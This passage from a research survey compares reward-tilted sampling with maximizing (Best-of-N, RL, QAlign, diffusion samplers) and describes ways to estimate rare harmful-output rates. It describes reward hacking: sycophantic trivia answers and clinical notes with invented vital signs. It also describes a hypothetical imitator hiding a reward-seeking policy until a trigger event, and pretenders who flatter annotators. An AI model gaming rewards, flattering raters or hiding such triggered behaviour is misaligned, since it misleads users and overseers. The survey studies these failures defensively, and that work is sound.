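| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single sample comes from choosing among many candidates, since Best-of-N achieves nearly as much. Much also comes from Phi-3.5-mini, which had the largest weight in every pool. One sample from that model beats every result in the first three rows, so a developer with access to it would do better to use it directly. The experiment used no learned reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

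The paper explains the value of varied models with a calculation. Suppose each model's evidence for the correct one of two answers, measured in log odds, follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. One model is then right 84% of the time, and four models with independent errors are right 97.7% of the time when combined. If their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, four models are right 89.7% of the time, and adding more models can't raise that above 92.1%.

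### Why hard selection can win

Hard selection beat SLOP sampling for all four generating models. The two-answer calculation suggests why: a single model is right 84% of the time if it picks the better-supported answer, but only about 70% of the time if it samples in proportion to the evidence. Once the weights are good enough for the combined score to estimate true reward well, sampling only adds mistakes. This is the maximizer's argument about averages, and it applies here because labels were used to correct the score.

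Hard selection can also depend far more than tilting on the exact weights. In the three-output example, always choosing the output with the highest value of log p0(y) + λ r(y) gives A when λ is below 1.10, B between 1.10 and 1.15, and C above 1.15. In the middle range, the true reward is 2, much better than the 0.29 from the best tilt, but with λ slightly higher it is −10.

### KL budgets and a different λ for each prompt

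Developers who have no true-reward labels often set a limit on KL divergence instead. Kwa and colleagues note that training procedures often adjust the penalty to keep KL near a target. Others stop training once KL reaches the target. According to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL can overshoot the target during ordinary training and later come back down, so stopping at the target may end training too early.

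When raw scores are tilted with a fixed λ, KL varies with the spread of each prompt's scores. For a weak tilt, KL is about λ²/2 times the variance of the scores. If one prompt's scores are three times as spread out as another's, the same λ produces about nine times as much KL for the first prompt. Giving both prompts the same KL budget would require a λ about one-third as large for the first. Converting scores to percentiles removes this difference because KL then depends only on λ.

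A KL budget that suits one method may be far too large for another. In the three-output example, Best-of-N does best at a KL of 1.96 nats, but the raw-score tilt does best at 0.06 nats. At 1.96 nats, the tilt's true reward is about −2.5.

Hsu and colleagues adapt the selection rule to each prompt. They use a family of penalties that runs from KL to chi-squared, and choose one closer to chi-squared when many responses to the prompt score near the maximum. They report that this works better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

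A developer who adapts λ to the proxy scores still can't tell from them whether the high ones are accurate. If C's true reward were 10 instead of −10, the proxy scores would be the same, but the best λ would be unlimited instead of 0.42. Suppose C's true reward is −10 on half of all prompts, and on the other half it is 6, matching its proxy score. The best single λ is then about 0.75, which gives an average true reward of 0.49. Choosing the best λ for each kind of prompt would raise the average to about 3.15, but the developer would need true-reward labels, or some other sign of C's quality, to tell the two kinds apart.

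### Labels that miss the rare outputs

HedgeTune and SLOP both need true-reward labels, and so does tuning the weight on a chi-squared penalty. A sample from the base model may miss the outputs that matter, which is also a problem when estimating a quantilizer's k. In the three-output example, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing C. Without C, the estimated covariance is positive at every λ, so the developer would keep strengthening the tilt.

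Labelling outputs from the tilted distribution works better. A sample of 200 at λ = 0.42 has only an 11% chance of missing C. A developer could therefore raise λ in small steps and stop when the covariance reaches zero, though each step requires labelling a new set of outputs.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured how much the choice of outputs to label can matter. They asked a language model trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the model could choose only the correct answer or the user's. Before tilting, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting at λ = 4 towards a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%. They then replaced the judge's score with the true reward wherever they had a label. With 256 labels on base-model outputs, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256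 labels on outputs chosen by their own method, envelope sampling, it was 2.1%.

Envelope sampling assumes that the true reward is within a fairly small distance of the judge's score. For each output, the developer finds the highest probability that a tilt could give it under any reward within that distance, and samples outputs in proportion to these maximum probabilities. Compared with the tilt towards the judge, this gives more weight to outputs that are rare but could become common after a small change in reward.

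Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a case with K equally likely bad outputs, a combined base probability of ε, and a judge that overrates every bad output. Sampling from the base model takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels to find them all. Envelope sampling takes about K log K, and no other method of choosing outputs can beat that by more than a constant factor. The trivia experiment fits this pattern, since collecting a label for every answer took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 base-model draws.

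Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the method on clinical notes written from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model stood in for physicians as the source of true rewards. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes, and the team then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

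These results favour correcting the reward over only weakening the tilt. In the trivia experiment, the error rate fell below the base model's even though λ stayed at 4. But Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically can't verify the assumption about how close the true reward is to the judge's score. If the judge is further off than they assume, the envelope may give too little weight to the outputs where the judge is most wrong.

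A λ that suits one mix of prompts can also be wrong for another. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the best single λ was 0.75. If users later sent only prompts where C is bad, that λ would give a true reward of −0.01, compared with 0.19 for the base model. The trivia experiment doesn't test unfamiliar questions, because it corrected scores only for answers that had labels. The rewritten instructions for clinical notes did carry over from eight notes to others, but only within one task and for one recurring error. SLOP's calibration and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so they don't test new kinds of prompt either.

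## What experiments show about sampling and maximizing

With enough true-reward labels, a developer can tell whether a tilt is too strong for one task. To learn whether tilting exploits a reward model less than maximizing does, researchers have to run both methods. The result can depend on whether they compare the methods at equal KL divergence from the base model, equal proxy reward or equal computation.

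### The first measurements

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues optimized GPT-3 models against proxy reward models in two ways, with Best-of-N and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for Best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. They chose the Best-of-N formula after seeing runs with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the result at N = 60,000.

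The Best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's score at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the peak comes at 6 nats, where N is about 1,100, the gold score falls back to its starting level only at 24 nats, where N is about 70 billion. The number of samples required therefore keeps Best-of-N away from the worst part of its curve. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

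Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with a KL penalty. The exact optimum of that objective is the tilted distribution, so this was an early test of tilting against maximizing. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably change the gold score. The gold score only leveled off sooner, much as if the developer had stopped an unpenalized run early. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the model, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they couldn't explain why.

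The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic one. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), derives its training objective from the formula for the tilted distribution. Training toward a tilted distribution therefore doesn't prevent true reward from peaking and then falling as the KL budget grows. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

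### Equal KL, equal reward or equal computation

Whether sampling or maximizing does better can depend on what is held equal. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, so a fixed share of any rise in proxy reward is real. At equal proxy reward, the two methods then have the same expected true reward. At equal KL, the tilt does slightly better. At a KL of 1.84 nats, for example, it raises the proxy reward by 1.92 standard deviations, while best-of-16 raises it by 1.77. At equal computation, the ranking depends on how efficiently the developer can sample from the tilt.

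Gao and colleagues found that the comparison between Best-of-N and unpenalized reinforcement learning also depends on the measure used. As KL increased, gold scores rose and then fell more slowly under reinforcement learning. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher gold peak. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. A change unrelated to reward can add KL without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

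The penalty experiment also gives a different result when the models are compared at equal proxy reward. The penalized model reaches a given proxy score at a lower KL than the unpenalized model, and gold reward depends only on KL. At the same proxy score, the penalized model therefore has a lower gold score before the gold reward peaks and a higher one after.

The computation a method needs can change while its target distribution stays the same. On a two-dimensional test problem, Madhow and colleagues' sampler needed about one-seventh as many queries to the base model as Best-of-N did for similar alignment strength, and less than a twelfth as many as exact rejection sampling. Comparing methods at equal proxy reward is the most informative way to measure exploitation, because it shows how much true reward each method delivers for the same proxy score.

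### Both methods on the same responses

Aouad and colleagues applied both methods to the same responses, which removed most of the difference in sampling. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then either selected from each pool with Best-of-N or calculated the tilt's probabilities over it exactly. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any tested strength and related it to M, the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy.

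For both methods, the peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant. With the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation for Best-of-N and 99.1% for the tilt. With the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. The fit was slightly worse when random noise changed a third of the preference labels, but the two methods still behaved alike. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

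The similar fits don't show that the two methods peak equally high, since two curves can have the same shape at different heights. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best N or λ using gold scores on the test prompts, so the peaks show what a developer could achieve with access to those scores. The number of draws limits the tilt, as it does in Soft Best-of-N. No response can become more than 8,192 times as likely, and outputs much rarer than 1 in 8,192 will usually be missing from the draws.

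Their theory gives a limit that applies to sampling and maximizing alike. Suppose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come within a constant factor of a limit of this form by using a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy is m(y), which a maximizer should ideally maximize, so raising K can never lower the expected true reward. The theory explains a plateau but not the decline seen with trained reward models.

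### QAlign against Best-of-N

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, tested a sampler called QAlign on language tasks. QAlign starts with one answer from the base model. At each step, it picks a random position in the current answer and has the base model rewrite everything from there. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp(λ(r(new) − r(old))) × length(old)/length(new)),

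and otherwise keeps the old one for another step. Over many steps, the share of time spent on each answer approaches its probability under the tilted distribution. (Faria and Smith write β for 1/λ.)

The first QAlign experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained specifically for mathematics, with up to 4,096 answers per problem. On GSM8K, Best-of-N initially had a lower error rate than QAlign, but its error rate later began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers and wording of GSM8K problems. There, QAlign eventually matched a majority vote among base-model answers, which uses no reward model.

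The second test used a general-purpose reward model with Tülu3-8B-SFT. The table gives percent accuracy with 1,024 answers per question. TruthfulQA contains misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
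| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Majority vote, DPO-trained model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign's average is 13.6 points above Best-of-N's, but much of this lead may come from voting. QAlign takes a majority vote over all the answers in its chain instead of returning a single draw from the tilted distribution. On IFEval, it returns the answer with the most word overlap with the others. A majority vote without a reward model beats Best-of-N by 8.8 points, which leaves 4.8 points for the tilt.

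Voting can also hide an output that a single draw might return. In the three-output example, A is the most likely output under the tilted distribution at λ = 1, so a vote over a long chain would return A, which has a true reward of 0. A single draw has an expected true reward of −1.26. At λ = 2, the vote would return C.

### How hard each method pushed

The comparison also differs in how strongly each method optimizes reward. Best-of-N becomes a stronger optimizer as the number of draws grows, whereas running QAlign for more steps brings it closer to a fixed target. Faria and Smith derive an approximate conversion between the two methods. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, Best-of-16 corresponds to a tilt with λ = 1.6, and Best-of-1,024 to one with λ = 3.1.

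QAlign's own tilt was probably much weaker than that. Faria and Smith set λ so that the chain accepted about half of its proposed rewrites. If scores are normally distributed, answers are equally long and each rewrite replaces the whole answer, this acceptance rate implies a rise in proxy reward of about 0.95 standard deviations, which Best-of-N achieves with three or four draws. But QAlign's rewrites keep the beginning of the answer, so the scores before and after a rewrite are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the same acceptance rate implies a rise of 1.35 standard deviations, about the same as Best-of-7. Best-of-1,024 raises the proxy reward by about 3.2 standard deviations.

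These figures are rough, because the scores in their experiments looked more like a mixture of two normal distributions. But they suggest that the table mostly compares mild with strong optimization. Best-of-N's error began to rise at a smaller budget in the second test than in the first, so its accuracy at 1,024 draws was probably not its best. When Huang et al. and Khalaf et al. tuned N, Best-of-N did about as well as their alternatives.

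QAlign's result is more credible because Faria and Smith chose λ from the acceptance rate on 128 GSM8K training questions, not from test accuracy, and used the same value on all five benchmarks. A developer without true-reward labels could do the same. QAlign rewrites only half an answer per step on average, so it needs about half the computation of independent sampling for the same number of answers, but its steps must run one after another.

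The comparison with DPO is more about how to reach a tilted distribution than whether to aim for one. The DPO-trained model learned from the same preference data as the reward model. On three of the five benchmarks, the DPO-trained model scored slightly higher than QAlign, while QAlign was clearly ahead on MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

### Images and rewards held out from optimization

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) uses a method called DAS to sample from a reward-tilted distribution over images. DAS uses sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several partly finished images, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it estimates the reward each particle would get once finished, then copies promising particles and drops poor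 ones. It gradually increases the reward's influence, a technique called tempering.

The DAS experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with either a learned aesthetic score or PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the proxy. Instead of a gold model, the evaluation used diversity and "unseen" rewards, other scores that the method hadn't optimized. The paper reports that DAS achieved higher target scores than every fine-tuning method tested, without sacrificing unseen rewards or diversity. In a harder test that limited the number of reward queries, existing methods lowered the unseen rewards, while DAS improved both target and unseen rewards by up to 20% over the original model.

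Kim and colleagues plot unseen rewards and diversity against the target reward, which makes their evidence for sampling stronger than QAlign's in one respect. If a sampler matches or exceeds another method's target reward and also does better on the unseen rewards, its advantage can't come from optimizing the target reward less.

However, part of DAS's advantage over the fine-tuned models may come from approximating the tilted distribution more accurately, rather than from sampling instead of maximizing. Kim and colleagues explain that fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at the same tilted distribution but tends to cover only some of its peaks. In a small test with a mixture of normal distributions, reinforcement learning and direct optimization through the reward model's gradients both missed some of the peaks, while sequential Monte Carlo found all of them.

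*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that image methods that sample from the tilted distribution and those that search for its most probable image are both prone to satisfying the reward with meaningless changes in noise. Both work directly on pixels or on a similarly unstructured internal representation, where many such changes are possible. On this account, restricting the kinds of change a method can make matters more than choosing between sampling and maximizing.

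### Samplers that haven't reached their target

A sampler may look safe only because it hasn't yet produced the outputs that have high probability under its target distribution. Suppose QAlign runs on the three-output example at λ = 2, with all outputs the same length and every step rewriting the whole output. The chain can't return C until the base model happens to propose it.

| Steps | Chance that the current output is C | Expected true reward |
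|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 62% | −5.6 |
| Unlimited | 96% | −9.6 |

With a strong tilt, the true reward falls after the first ten steps as the chain gets closer to its target, just as it falls with more draws in Best-of-N. Stopping at ten steps would therefore make the tilt look safe. Convergence to a fixed distribution prevents endless overoptimization, but it helps only if that distribution is good.

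Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, argue that image samplers face this difficulty in practice. Sequential Monte Carlo is exact only with infinitely many particles, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the target's KL divergence from the base model. By this rule, the tilt in the table, with a KL of 6.55, would need about 700 particles. Oh and colleagues show that standard methods can miss high-reward images when these are very rare. In one of their small tests, DAS placed many of its particles in poor regions. They instead run several chains with different reward strengths and let them exchange states. The chains with a weak reward explore widely, and the chain with the full reward can adopt the states they find.

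Earlier samplers may therefore have avoided some reward-model errors by failing to find them. This explains the DAS results less well, because DAS scored higher than fine-tuning on the target reward. But a better sampler could still find high-scoring images that both DAS and the fine-tuned models missed.

Newer samplers are getting closer to their targets. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a function that predicts which unfinished outputs will lead to high rewards, and use it to guide the particles. On text and image generation, they report better scores on the main objectives than other inference-time methods with the same computation, and a trade-off between quality and diversity. Higher scores on an optimized objective are evidence of better sampling, but it takes a separate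 measure of quality to show whether the objective was worth optimizing.

### Where the studies agree and clash

| Study | Methods compared | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty | KL | Same gold score |
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning | Proxy reward | Similar gold scores, with a higher peak for reinforcement learning |
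| Aouad and colleagues | Best-of-N and tilting | Pool of responses | Both peaks grow with √(log M) |
| Faria and Smith | Best-of-N and a vote over QAlign's answers | Number of answers | QAlign ahead by 13.6 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Sequential Monte Carlo and fine-tuning | Not matched, but the sampler had the higher target reward | Unseen rewards and diversity preserved |

The language experiments consistently show that an untuned maximizer can lose true reward as optimization grows, and that a mild, fixed tilt can avoid much of this loss. They provide little evidence that tilting is still better once a developer has chosen a good N or stopped training at the right time. The experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest it isn't, since the penalty was no better than early stopping. Coste and colleagues found that a weak penalty removed the remaining overoptimization from their ensembles,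 but this doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because early stopping might have removed it too.

The image results of Kim and colleagues are the main evidence that sampling can do better than maximizing without giving up proxy reward. They conflict with the null result on KL penalties, but the two studies used different measures and types of model, and their trained models matched the tilted distribution to different degrees. An experiment could settle the matter by drawing single outputs from a well-converged approximation of the tilted distribution, comparing them with Best-of-N at the same average proxy reward, and measuring quality independently.

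### Errors that the tests can't detect

A gold model can share mistakes with the proxy. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen-based proxies, which makes shared mistakes from pretraining less likely. But the gold model also supplied the training labels, as in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments, so the experiments couldn't count its biases as errors. An unseen reward can reveal some of these errors, but not a bias that both scores got from people's preferences. Checking against correct answers, as with mathematics problems, avoids this difficulty, but only for tasks that have such answers.

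Most of the models are also small by current standards. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and that the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This somewhat eases the concern about size, but a more capable model might produce deceptive or harmful outputs that neither of these could write.

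Averages are least informative about rare, severe failures. Benchmark accuracy counts a harmless slip and a dangerous answer as the same error. Even if a tilt raised the probability of a dangerous output from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test that sampled one answer to each of 500 questions would have a 95% chance of missing it.

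## Whether the base model is safe enough to inherit from

If a method makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, it makes harmful outputs at most 100 times as likely. For example, if the base model produces a harmful output once in a million draws, the method does so at most once in 10,000. A person who asks one question might accept that risk, but a service that gives a billion answers could expect up to 100,000 harmful ones, compared with 1,000 from the base model.

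| Base model's harm rate | Highest rate with a ratio cap of 100 | Most harmful outputs to expect in a million answers | In a billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001 | 1 |

The developer needs a base rate of one in 100 billion to guarantee that the expected number of harmful outputs in a billion answers is no more than one. Even then, the chance of at least one harmful output could be 63%. The base rate is an average over the prompts users send. The cap holds for every prompt, so it also limits the average.

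### Harm that the reward ignores and harm that it favours

These limits describe the worst case, in which every harmful output gets the largest possible increase in probability. The actual harm rate is the base rate times the average probability ratio among the base model's harmful outputs. For a quantilizer, that average is the share of harmful outputs above the cut-off, divided by q.

If q = 0.01 and harmful outputs score like any others, 1% of them are above the cut-off and the harm rate doesn't change. If half of them are above it, the rate rises fiftyfold. If all of them are, it rises a hundredfold, and if none are, it falls to zero.

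The exponential tilt behaves similarly. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful outputs follow the same distribution shifted up by δ. Tilting then multiplies the harm rate by exp(λδ). At λ = 2, the harm rate rises by a factor of 7.4 if harmful outputs score one point higher on average, falls by the same factor if they score one point lower, and doesn't change if they score the same.

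A score for prose style probably has little to do with hidden security flaws in code, so tilting by it need not make such flaws more common. But annotators tend to prefer sycophantic answers, so tilting by their preferences will make sycophancy more common. A developer can check for a known kind of harm by scoring some examples and comparing their scores with those of ordinary outputs, while the cap is meant for harms that nobody has thought to check.

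### What an imitator hasn't ruled out

Taylor's guarantee is most appealing when the base distribution imitates people. But it caps harm at a multiple of the imitator's harm rate, which can be much higher than the rate among the people it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem undermines KL penalties in particular.

A policy that stays close to a good model of a trusted person may still be far from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. Training a predictive model minimizes KL(person‖model), which is only 0.01 here. A policy that copies the model has a KL of zero from the model but an infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

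Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It assigns every program that might be generating the demonstrators' behaviour a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits.

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Add instructions to behave identically until some event E occurs, and from then on to follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
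2. The additions take Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. The new program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. If E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions so far. No amount of past data can separate them, and their relative weights haven't changed.
4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief is on the reward-seeking policy. Following that policy from then on costs at most Δ bits of KL, or about 0.69Δ nats.

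If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the reward-seeking policy a probability of about one in a billion, and a KL budget of 20.8 nats would let an agent follow that policy every time. A ratio cap of 100 on the agent's whole history would limit the agent's probability of following it to about one in 10 million.

The bound doesn't depend on how well the demonstrators behaved. It depends on the amount of training data only because more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extremely slowly. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

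How much the theorem matters in practice depends on Δ. Code for a policy search would surely take hundreds of bits. At 500 bits the bound is 347 nats, compared with about 10 for Gao and colleagues' largest Best-of-N run. The argument is therefore more relevant to an agent with a KL budget for its whole lifetime than to a model that writes one answer.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation while the unmodified model played the student. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

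With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The first few silent turns used much of the 20 nats. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% of those with the 10-nat agent.

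A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model has a probability of roughly one in 22,000 under that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so they conclude that the model overestimates such simple behaviour. Their guess about the training data is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The silent teacher is also merely unhelpful. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's assumption that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple.

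### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. Suppose three plausible models give an ordinary reply probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and silence 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The pessimistic imitator gives the reply 0.98 and silence 0. With the remaining probability of 0.02, it asks a person for help.

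If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the demonstrator. A developer can make the set as likely as desired to contain the true model by keeping more models in it, but this leads to more requests for help. In theory, the requests become rare over time.

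Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator yet. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might not include every plausible account of the demonstrator.

### Whether a tilted model is still predicting text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a more hopeful possibility, the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a model trained on a reward still predicts text, but only text that meets some condition. If the reward is 1 when a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, the trained model predicts what the camera would record given that a cat is there, rather than acquiring a goal of producing cats. Korbak and colleagues' derivation supports this view when training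 includes a KL penalty and reaches its target.

If the hypothesis is right, the model writes a harmful plan only when the author it is predicting would write one. That makes the choice of condition very important, but the reward may not determine it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training for helpfulness, which might produce text by a very helpful AI or by one pretending to be helpful, because both would earn a high reward.

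Suppose sincere helpers write 99.9% of the relevant text under the base model and pretenders write 0.1%. If both get the same scores, tilting does not change these shares. If the pretenders score 3 points higher because they flatter the annotators, their share rises to 2% at λ = 1 and 29% at λ = 2. The same calculation of inherited harm therefore applies to a conditioned predictor as to any other tilted model.

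The program in Cohen and colleagues' proof is another possible author. It writes like the demonstrators until something new happens, so a reward based on its earlier text can't penalize it. The hopeful and pessimistic views can therefore use the same formula but disagree about how much probability the base model gives to such authors.

Hubinger and colleagues accept some of the evidence against their hypothesis. Pre-training mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what people write, so the model can still write things no person would. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model settle on a few outputs, which an exact Bayesian update wouldn't do. It may change the model in other ways that are harder to see. To make the condition easier to interpret, they suggest asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of that probability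 as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend at least keeping the reward bounded.

### Estimating the base rate

Whichever view is right, a developer needs to know the base model's harm rate. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If none of 10,000 outputs is harmful, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), and a ratio cap of 100 would then allow a harm rate of about 3%.

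Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss by checking only one answer. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the safety training. For each request, they compared the answer produced by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

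| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who ran Best-of-10,000 on Llama-3.1-8B would therefore have had a harmful response among the candidates for about three-quarters of these requests. Whether Best-of-N returned it would depend on the reward model.

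To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers common. They draw outputs from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

The average of these weights, counting harmless outputs as zero, estimates the original model's harm rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If a developer also multiplied each weight by exp(λ r(y)) / Z, the same samples could be used to estimate the harm rate after tilting. Comparing the two rates would show whether the reward favours the harm.

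The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognizes harm. It can also underestimate the rate if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model does. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the rate. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, but the worst of 25 paraphrases had a rate of 0.15%.

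A developer therefore has to consider prompts that no test included. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger future set will be. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a given harmful output. They then fit a line to the ten most dangerous prompts, on a scale where a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p for the worst one by the same factor.

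For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1 in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have p = 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 will have p = 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models and two of their base models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of all their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

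Researchers have estimated much smaller probabilities only in simpler settings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the top choice of a model with one to four layers. They used about 4 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

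The best methods tested draw inputs from a distribution tilted towards the rare token and then correct for the tilt. These methods fail if they can't find any input that produces the token. An alternative fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates to the rare event, so it doesn't need to find such an input, but it was less accurate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps, much as nine successive one-in-ten events have a combined probability of one in a billion. Their method often had less bias than the best earlier method based on activations. But that earlier method tends to overestimate the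 probability, which they note can be preferable when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

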